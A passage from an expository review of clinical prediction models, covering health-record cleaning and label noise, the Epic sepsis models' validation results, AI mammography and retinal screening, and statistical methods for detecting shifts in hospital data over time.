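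Merging can also remove useful distinctions. In the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), code 250.42 means uncontrolled type 2 diabetes with kidney complications. The first three digits alone mean only diabetes. Converting records to a standard format can lose detail too. The OMOP Common Data Model is a widely used layout for research on health records, and *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) describes "unavoidable semantic loss" in converting records to it, partly because it cannot express some of the context of a clinical entry.

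Marteau, Hornback and colleagues (2025), in *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data*, measured the effect of merging codes at Shriners Children's, a North American hospital system. They predicted which patients with craniofacial microsomia, a condition in which the ear and jaw are underdeveloped, also had a psychiatric diagnosis. The average AUC was 0.713 with the original codes and 0.700 with OMOP codes, a difference they do not consider significant. Grouping the OMOP codes into broader categories lowered the AUC further.

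This experiment covered one condition in one hospital system, so it could not show the main benefit of common codes, which is that a model can work elsewhere. Harmonisation also did not fully join the old records to the new, since only about half of the ICD-9 procedure codes shared a mapping with an ICD-10 code.

### Settling labels

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels often come from billing codes, which coders usually enter after discharge. These codes may leave out a disease, exaggerate it, or record one that doctors only suspected. Experts can correct these errors, known as label noise, by reading the whole chart. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared automatically selected pneumonia cases with a manually checked set. The automatic method came close overall, but errors in a minority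 of cases changed the mortality rate substantially. Narrowing the group of patients helped, but the researchers warn that this can introduce biases that are hard to estimate.

Even a death may be missing from a hospital's records if the patient died elsewhere. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compares a database of people with advanced lung cancer to a more complete source of death dates. For patients on platinum-based drugs, the database overstated median survival by about half a month. In a simulated version that captured only 72.5% of deaths, the error grew to 2.2 months.

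At that capture rate, the data would show only 116 of the 160 deaths in the worked example, a mortality of 11.6%. A model trained on these labels would underestimate the risk of death but would seem well calibrated on held-out data, because the test labels would have the same error. Missing labels are therefore more dangerous than missing inputs, which are visible as gaps in the data.

Expert review can remove information too. If three of five radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray, a majority vote labels the case "pneumonia" and discards the disagreement. Recording that 60% of them saw pneumonia would let the model learn that the image was ambiguous.

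### When doctors order tests

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) showed the value of gaps and timing in a study of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its data come from 2001 to 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and the circumstances of its order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. The circumstances included the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

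For 233 of the 272 tests, merely having the test was associated with the chance of survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. For most of these, tested patients were less likely to survive, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol, they were more likely to, probably because doctors order these at routine check-ups. A missing test can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on the test. Adding data from two consecutive tests improved predictions based on age, sex and race for 174 kinds of test. For 118 of these (68%), the circumstances in which the test was ordered predicted survival better than the results did.

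White blood cell counts show why. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at four in the morning, but 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at four in the afternoon. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of the order partly reflects their judgement. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the effect.

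Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, each built on a single kind of test, so the study does not show that timing would add as much to a model that already had diagnoses and medication. They also warn that a model using timing may work only in the hospitals where it was trained, and that it needs updating as practices change.

The timing of measurements in raw data can mislead researchers as well as models. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how researchers found a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often.

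### Learning from unharmonised records

If cleaning loses information, a model might do better by learning from nearly everything in the record. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early test of this idea. The team took data from 216,221 hospital stays in San Francisco and Chicago and put each patient's events in chronological order in a common format called FHIR, but kept each hospital's own codes. Neural networks then learned from the entire sequence, which averaged more than 200,000 items of data per stay by discharge.

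One day after admission, the networks predicted in-hospital death with an AUC of 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a conventional model. At a threshold that caught 80% of deaths, staff using the networks would have had to check about seven or eight patients to find one who would die, compared with 14 or 15 using the conventional model.

However, the conventional model was a logistic regression with 28 inputs. The networks used far more data and a more flexible method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving the data unharmonised. Rajkomar and colleagues also trained a separate network for each hospital, and they acknowledge that the lack of common codes limits how well a model trained at one hospital transfers to another. The study shows that developers can do without manual harmonisation within a hospital, but it does not test whether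 harmonised data would have produced worse predictions.

Recent work uses foundation models, which learn general patterns from a very large dataset and can then be applied to many tasks. The largest described so far is Comet, from Microsoft and the medical-records software company Epic. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). It learns by predicting the next event in a record, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or the passage of three months. To estimate a patient's risk of an outcome, it generates many possible futures and counts how many contain that outcome. If 6 of 60 futures include a stroke, the estimated risk is 10%.

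Comet matched or beat single-purpose models on most of 78 tasks. Its AUC for 30-day readmission was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best of the others. It did worse on every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team does not know why. All the models learned from data in the same database, so these results are again better evidence about the method than about cleaning.

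These data were also partly cleaned. Waxler and colleagues excluded children and anyone without two face-to-face visits within two years. They kept only the 1,000 most common numerical laboratory tests, replaced each result with one of ten ranges, and left out vital signs and clinical notes. Other developers clean more heavily. The model in *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) was trained on records in which ICD-9 codes had been converted to ICD-10, diagnosis codes shortened to three digits, and rare codes removed. These models differ from conventional ones mainly because they keep the order and timing of events. Comet, for example, uses markers for elapsed time, which let it learn from long gaps between visits.

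Using long sequences also creates new problems. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, point out that chronic diseases appear repeatedly in a record. A model can score well by repeating old diagnoses unless researchers count new ones separately. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, found that the usual way of joining records into one long stream gives more weight to patients with long histories. Even "raw" data therefore reflect choices about whose records count most. Changing how they assembled the training sequences raised F1 by a relative 9.3% across four tasks, without new data or a different model.

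Foundation models also remain sensitive to local practice. In *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025), the AUC for predicting death among patients with typical records fell only slightly at a second hospital, from 0.88 to 0.86. For predicting admission to intensive care, it fell from 0.79 to 0.56. A likely reason is that intensive-care admission depends on local bed availability and customs, which differ more between hospitals than the signs of approaching death do.

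Some evidence favours harmonising at this scale. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model trained on records from over five million patients in Taiwan and the United States, after its developers had aligned the codes in the two countries' records. When data were limited, adding aligned records from the other country's system helped more than repeating records from a single site. To settle whether cleaning helps, researchers would need to train the same large model on raw and cleaned versions of the same records, which none of these studies did.

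### Identical records, different outcomes

Some errors remain however well developers clean the data, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes, like the 100 emergency callers. The lowest error rate that any model can reach with a given set of inputs is called the Bayes error. For an outcome that either happens or does not, it is

Bayes error = Σ over x of P(x) × min[P(y = 1 | x), 1 − P(y = 1 | x)].

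For each combination of inputs x, the best possible rule predicts the more common outcome and is wrong whenever the less common one occurs. Suppose "test missing" is the only input in the example of the 1,000 patients. Most patients survive in both groups, so the best rule predicts survival for everyone, with an error of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%. Knowing whether the test is missing does not reduce the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions, but it improves the estimate of risk, which helps staff decide whom to watch.

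A more powerful algorithm cannot get below 16% with the same input, and neither can rescaling, regrouping or imputing from it. Merging codes can even raise the limit by making different patients look alike. Only new information can lower it. Suppose a measurement of blood oxygen divides the 200 untested patients into 100 with a 70% risk of death and 100 with a 10% risk. The best rule now makes 30 mistakes in the first group, 10 in the second and 80 among the tested patients, so the error falls to 12%. (Correcting a faulty value from the paper chart can help in the same way, because it brings in information that the dataset lacked.)

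Cleaning can, however, appear to lower the error. Deleting the 200 incomplete records reduces the measured error from 16% to 10%, but only because the test no longer includes the hardest patients. Subedar and colleagues raise the same concern about filters that remove conflicting cases. Sáez and colleagues suggest that a system could review, skip or fix cases in these overlapping regions, or use an additional model for them. Reviewing them may uncover wrong labels. Skipping them leaves data that understate the uncertainty among patients. An additional model will help only if it has better inputs or the first model had not reached the limit.

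### Should the data fit the model?

Sáez and colleagues want AI to fit the data rather than the reverse, and warn that "excessive curation might lead to an unreal dataset". The worked example supports this warning, since a hospital cannot exclude its sickest patients. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a review by Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), also supports it, concluding that tests on curated data often overstate how well a system performs in practice.

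Marteau and colleagues chose to improve their hospital system's data before working on models, because a model's performance depends on what it learns from. A model trained on raw records will learn wrong labels along with right ones. This may have happened with Comet, which flagged most patients with joint diseases as being at risk of osteoarthritis, whatever their eventual diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues suggest that it did so partly because osteoarthritis is common and partly because early diagnoses are often inaccurate or imprecise.

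Records also reflect past unfairness. Zeng and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it learned from data shaped by unequal use of healthcare. Informative missingness makes this harder to deal with. A test may be missing because a doctor saw no need for it or because the patient could not get an appointment. A model that treats both gaps as a sign of good health will repeat the inequality.

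The arguments for and against cleaning each hold for a different part of the data. Inputs should resemble what the system will receive in use, so developers should clean them only in ways that software can repeat for each new patient. There is little reason to keep labels raw, because the model never receives them in use and errors in them teach it the wrong answers. Developers can compare recorded deaths with a national register, have experts check a sample of diagnoses, and choose an outcome that measures illness rather than the amount of care a patient received.

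For inputs, a sensible compromise is to flag faults instead of erasing them. If a monitor reports an oxygen saturation of 140%, the dataset can keep the original number, a blank or imputed value for the model to use, and a flag marking the reading as implausible. Sáez and colleagues propose such tagging and call for more research on how to combine curation with gaps that are themselves informative. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* already does something similar. It uses imputed values for 39 laboratory tests but retains some information about which tests staff measured, and its developers calculated how much that pattern contributed.

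Flags cannot correct a biased label, and they lose their meaning when staff change their habits, as happened with the bedside analysers. To find out whether flags help, developers could train the same model on raw inputs, cleaned inputs, and cleaned inputs with flags. They would then need to test all three versions on every eligible patient from a later year and another hospital, including those whose records a filter would have removed.

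## How do conventionally built models do in routine care?

Some models trained on curated data and then frozen have worked well in routine care, and others have failed. The most useful evidence comes from tests of products on patients at hospitals and clinics that were using them or preparing to.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a logistic regression model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes.

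*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so in most cases the alerts would have given doctors little new information.

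The main cause was the choice of outcome. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and a held-out test will not expose the problem. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little use to hospitals.

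These results are for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released a second version in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### The second version

The new model uses gradient boosting to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure. A hospital can retrain it on local records before switching it on. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran unseen in the background at the same sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new model and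 7% to 14% for the old one.

Epic had changed the outcome, the algorithm and the scope for local training at once, so this comparison can't show which change helped most. Local training may not be essential for a respectable AUC. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the general version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and obtained an AUC of 0.86.

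Alert thresholds carried over less well. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients, even with a model trained on Michigan's own records.

The new model's performance also held steady over several months. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals from January to May 2023 and did not update it afterwards. Between March and August 2024, it scored 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results. Its AUC was 0.89, and the team found no decline from week to week.

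That figure needs some interpretation, because 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose patients with sepsis outrank other inpatients 75% of the time and outrank people who go home 97% of the time. If two-thirds of the patients without sepsis go home, then

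AUC = (1/3 × 0.75) + (2/3 × 0.97) = 0.90.

The same effect may explain part of the variation that Wong and colleagues found. The two health systems with the highest AUCs had a median stay of about five hours, compared with roughly a day at the other two. Wong and colleagues also suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient reaches hospital than when it develops on a ward.

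A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Most studies take one score per patient, usually the highest, but a clinician sees a succession of scores and must decide each time whether to act. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested, for every hour of every stay, whether the model's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. They then simulated a common remedy, silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first. An early false alert could now silence a later correct one, and the AUC fell to 0.53.

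The reported AUCs also do not cover some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and so excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and some of those patients presumably arrived very ill.

A good AUC also does not mean that fewer patients die. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study linking the Epic model to better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version, but it was a before-and-after comparison and may have counted milder cases in the later period. Evidence for some rival systems is more encouraging. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, describe a warning system called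 TREWS, whose use was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Google developed a system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures for the system to grade. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too poor.

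Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, and slow internet connections held up the queue. A rejected photograph meant referring the patient to a specialist, which could require a trip to another clinic on another day. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought they could read the photograph themselves.

This study is also old, and it is weak evidence of how accurate today's retinal software is. It is still a useful example because the system detected inputs it could not handle and gave no result for them, as Sáez and colleagues ask. The clinics then had to deal with those cases.

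### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for a conventionally built model comes from a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each examination. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were roughly the top tenth. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

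The trial assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

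| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that the new procedure is not appreciably worse on this measure, but not whether it is better. The procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

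The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer that would never have caused symptoms raises it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference may be cancers that the next screening round would have found. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones and that the lowest-grade non-invasive type did not increase, which gives some reassurance about overdiagnosis.

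Every woman in the AI group very likely had the same model. Hernström and colleagues name one software version, 1.7.0, for the whole trial, though they do not state outright that it was frozen. An earlier report on the same trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, adds that revisions to the protocol changed none of its procedures.

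*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The update raised the AUC from 0.908 to 0.928. It moved 81 cancers into the top risk category but moved 35 out of it. Under the Swedish procedure, the women with those 35 cancers would have lost their second reader. The update is probably an improvement overall, but strictly speaking, the Swedish results apply only to the older version.

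Results from ordinary screening programmes are consistent with the trial's. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

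### Why mammography suits a frozen model

Mammography nearly meets the assumption that P_train equals P_use. Every woman in the trial had the same standard views of each breast, taken on one make of machine. Whether an image exists does not depend on how worried a doctor was, so mammography has little of the informative missingness that affects blood tests. A tumour also looks the same after a hospital adopts new billing codes or record software.

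The labels were also good. Lång and colleagues report that the developers trained and tested Transpara on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and several makes of machine. Biopsy results confirmed the cancers. The developers also marked visible tumours that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms, so the model could learn to find such cancers. The first Epic model, by contrast, learned from cases that doctors had already recognised.

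Image quality still has to be controlled, as the Thai clinics found. The Swedish software failed to process 342 examinations, or 0.6% of those in the AI group. Two radiologists read these in the usual way, as part of a service that was already staffed and in the same building. The Thai system rejected a far larger share of its images, and the fallback was to refer the patient.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the task is to spot something in an image. Success at those tasks is weak evidence of how well models work when they depend on what staff choose to measure and record.

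### How much performance is lost elsewhere?

*Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, attributes inconsistent results to differences in hospitals' patients, practices and data quality. The loss of performance varies among the models with results detailed enough to compare, including several from earlier sections.

| Model | Original or vendor's AUC | AUC at other sites or times |
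|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1, Michigan | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1, four health systems | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2, trained locally, four health systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2, general version, Boston area | 0.83–0.86 | 0.86 |
| Duke model of death in hospital | 0.87 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Boston neural network for death after intensive-care admission | about 0.90 | 0.81 |
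| Foundation model, predicting death | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Foundation model, predicting intensive-care admission | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The results range from a small gain to a loss of 0.23, so large losses are not inevitable. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because they are not a random sample of medical models and the comparisons differ in design. In the second row, researchers applied one unchanged model and one definition of sepsis, yet the AUC differed by 0.19 between health systems. A hospital can therefore learn little about how well a model will perform there from a single good or bad result elsewhere.

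A model's measured performance can depend almost as much on how the outcome is defined as on the hospital. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They also cite a test of the first Epic model in which the AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The second version showed no such drop when they excluded predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but its AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

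### Would resilience have prevented the failures?

Adaptation would not have fixed the first sepsis model. If it had kept learning from billing codes and doctors' orders, it would have become better at predicting what doctors already knew. Someone had to recognise that the model was trained to predict the wrong outcome and choose another. Monitoring would have revealed the problem only if it used a better definition of sepsis than the training data did.

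Continual learning could even add a new fault, because a model's alerts can affect the records it later learns from. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected partly because a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient will be recorded as having sepsis, and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues raise this concern about their own test, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

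Differences between patients are a better target. Local training and local thresholds are both adaptation in the broad sense, and the sepsis studies suggest that hospitals need at least local thresholds. Neither requires a model that keeps changing after installation.

A system can respond to missing or poor inputs. Epic's advice to disregard early scores without a blood count is a crude response. It is safer than showing an unreliable number, but it leaves up to 30% of sepsis patients without a usable warning. Requesting the missing test, as Sáez and colleagues would favour, might help these patients more if the laboratory could return the result quickly.

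Poor fit with clinical work is the hardest failure to address by technical means. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, the second Epic model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. Even so, four out of five flagged patients did not have it, because sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of the visits analysed. These false alerts were not caused by unfamiliar patients or a changed population. Some sepsis models can withhold uncertain predictions, which might remove some of these alerts, but staff would still need time to check the rest. *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings*, which draws on 22 earlier reviews, lists poor compatibility with workflow, a lack of adaptability and limited evidence of clinical impact among the main barriers to using AI.

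### When a static model is good enough

Static models have held up when staff collected the inputs in a standard way and the outcome did not depend on what clinicians had already decided. Setting the threshold on local patients also helped. The Swedish team chose the cut-off for its highest-risk group from the scores it observed among the women being screened. A radiologist also looked at every image, so a wrong score did not decide a woman's care by itself.

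Conventionally built models have done badly when the label recorded doctors' behaviour, as in the first sepsis model, or when the prediction depended on local customs, as with admission to intensive care. Using a threshold copied from another hospital is also risky, even if the model ranks patients well. Some static models have also been given inputs collected in conditions their developers had not planned for, such as a brightly lit clinic.

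These studies provide the least evidence about how models perform over time. Recruitment for the Swedish trial lasted 20 months, and the test at Mass General Brigham ended 15 months after its training data did. In the Boston intensive-care records, the largest drop in performance came when the hospital replaced its software, about seven years into the data. A model can pass a one-year test simply because no such change happened during that year.

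## Can a system tell that something is unfamiliar?

A monitoring system could detect that this month's data as a whole differ from earlier data, or that one patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Either can happen without the other. If a ward that used to admit patients of all ages begins to admit mostly people over 80, the monthly figures change a great deal, even though the model was trained on many such patients. A single patient with a new disease, however, hardly changes a monthly average.

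The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) considers accuracy checks better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring, because outcomes must be known first. Most other methods compare inputs or the model's outputs, which are available immediately.

### The distance between two months

The Jensen-Shannon distance is a common way to compare two batches of data. Suppose a laboratory test is positive in 50% of patients one month and 90% the next. With the positive share first, the two months are P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), and their average is M = (0.7, 0.3).

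The next step is to measure how far each month lies from this average. For each possible result, take the month's share and multiply it by the logarithm of that share divided by the average share, then add up:

D(P‖M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.126

D(Q‖M) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168

The mean of these two numbers, 0.147, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.38, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no value in common.

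The Jensen-Shannon distance has a fixed scale, which is an advantage over the population stability index. That index becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two periods, as happened with heart rate at the Boston hospital when its item number changed. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the old and new item numbers would be 1.

A distance above 0 can arise by chance even when nothing has changed. If the positive share rises from 50% to 60%, the distance is 0.09. With 50 patients tested each month, chance alone produces a difference at least that large about one time in three. A hospital therefore has to compare each distance with the variation expected by chance in a batch of that size.

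### Mapping the months

A year of monthly data gives 66 pairs of months to compare. Multidimensional scaling turns the table of distances into a map with one point per month, placed so that the distances between points match the table as closely as possible. If the test is positive in 50% of patients in January, 60% in February and 90% in March, the distances are 0.09 from January to February, 0.30 from February to March and 0.38 from January to March. The three points lie almost on a straight line, with a wide gap between February and March.

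On such a map, a slow trend appears as a continuous path, a sudden change as a gap, and the seasons as loops. The map can show when the data changed, but someone still has to find out why. Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues (2020), in *EHRtemporalVariability*, mapped the causes of 512,000 deaths in the Valencia region of Spain between 2000 and 2012. They found a yearly cycle, outlying months during three influenza epidemics, and a gap in 2009, when Spain changed its death certificate. In the records of patients with autism at Boston Children's Hospital, they found a jump in October 1998. It coincided with the annual update of diagnosis codes, but the documented changes did not explain it, and the cause is still unclear.

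Real records have dozens or hundreds of columns, so analysts usually compress them into two or three dimensions before calculating distances, which loses some detail. Alternatively, they can train a classifier, which can use all the columns together, to predict which period a patient came from. If the periods are alike, it can do no better than chance. In the example of the test that goes from 50% to 90% positive, assigning positive results to the second month and negative results to the first is correct for 90% of the second month's patients and 50% of the first month's. If the months have equal numbers of patients, that is 70% overall, compared with 50% by chance. The columns the classifier relies on most show where to look for the cause of the change.

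### Twelve years of Boston data

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes on such a map coincide with changes in how well models predict. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston database. They divided the admissions into 12 yearly batches, trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model on each, and tested every model on all 12. The models predicted death in hospital from age, sex, ethnic group, and diagnosis and procedure codes.

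On the map, the data formed two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. When the researchers grouped the years by the random forest's sensitivity instead, the split fell one year earlier. Models generally did best on years from the same side of the split as their training data. The main cause of the split was the hospital's move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in 2015. It remained even though the researchers had already merged both sets of codes into common chapters.

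The statistical evidence for the match is weaker than it looks. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for nearly every measure of performance. But the test treats the 12 years as independent, and neighbouring years resemble each other. Almost any two quantities that drift over time will divide into an early group and a late one. If each split the 12 years at a random point, the two splits would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time.

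The database also disguises dates, so the year assigned to an admission may be off by one. The three dimensions the researchers kept capture only 15% of the variation in the data. Neither problem seems to have determined the result, since the main findings held when the researchers used three-year groups and when they compressed the data differently. A more serious limitation is that the study contains only one large event, which the hospital knew about in advance. The researchers also built the map from all 12 years of data at once, whereas a hospital watching in early 2016 would have had only a few months of data from beyond the gap.

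### Emergency calls in Valencia

The same group has since built these methods into its dashi software library, which draws the maps, trains models on each period and tests them on the other periods. It can also compare hospitals, giving one score for how much they differ as a group and another for how much each differs from the rest.

In the paper on dashi, Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied it to 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region from 2014 to 2025. A language model first converted each dispatcher's notes into a list of numbers. The map showed a sharp break at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and how it stored information. Models trained only on data from before the break did worst in later years, so in this case a visible shift was accompanied by a loss of accuracy.

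In 2020, by contrast, models predicted life-threatening emergencies better than in other years, whichever years they had been trained on, even though the data changed noticeably in March. The researchers attribute this to the lockdown, which reduced the variety of accidents and routine emergencies and so made the remaining calls easier to classify. An alarm in March 2020 would have correctly detected the change in the data but wrongly suggested that the predictions had become less reliable.

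Dashi does not yet have thresholds for raising alarms, so a person has to read the plots and decide whether to act. The developers plan to derive thresholds from further studies.

### Do alarms track a loss of accuracy?

Alarms that monitor a model's inputs can detect real changes in systems already in use. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a gradient-boosting model with 48 inputs to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring system raised an alarm in mid-2023 about one input, the latest value of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Staff traced the change to a new test kit introduced in March. The delay is understandable because the model uses each patient's most recent result, and results from the old kit remained in the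 records until patients were tested again. However, a shift in one of 48 inputs does not show that the model ranked patients any worse.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied both alarms and accuracy, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death within two weeks. They compared several detectors on artificial changes, including classifiers of the kind described above. The best detector used a permutation test to compare the model's outputs in two periods. The test pools the cases from both periods, repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups, and counts how often these groups differ as much as the real ones did.

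The detector raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, D-dimer (used to look for clots) and BNP (used to look for heart failure). Accuracy fell in several groups of patients. After the D-dimer change, the AUC dropped by 0.09 for patients with circulatory diseases and 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It also found none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but with a two-week rolling window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. The length of the window can thus determine whether a hospital gets an alarm. The accuracy losses that Subasri and colleagues report followed detected shifts, so they provide little evidence of how often accuracy falls without an alarm.

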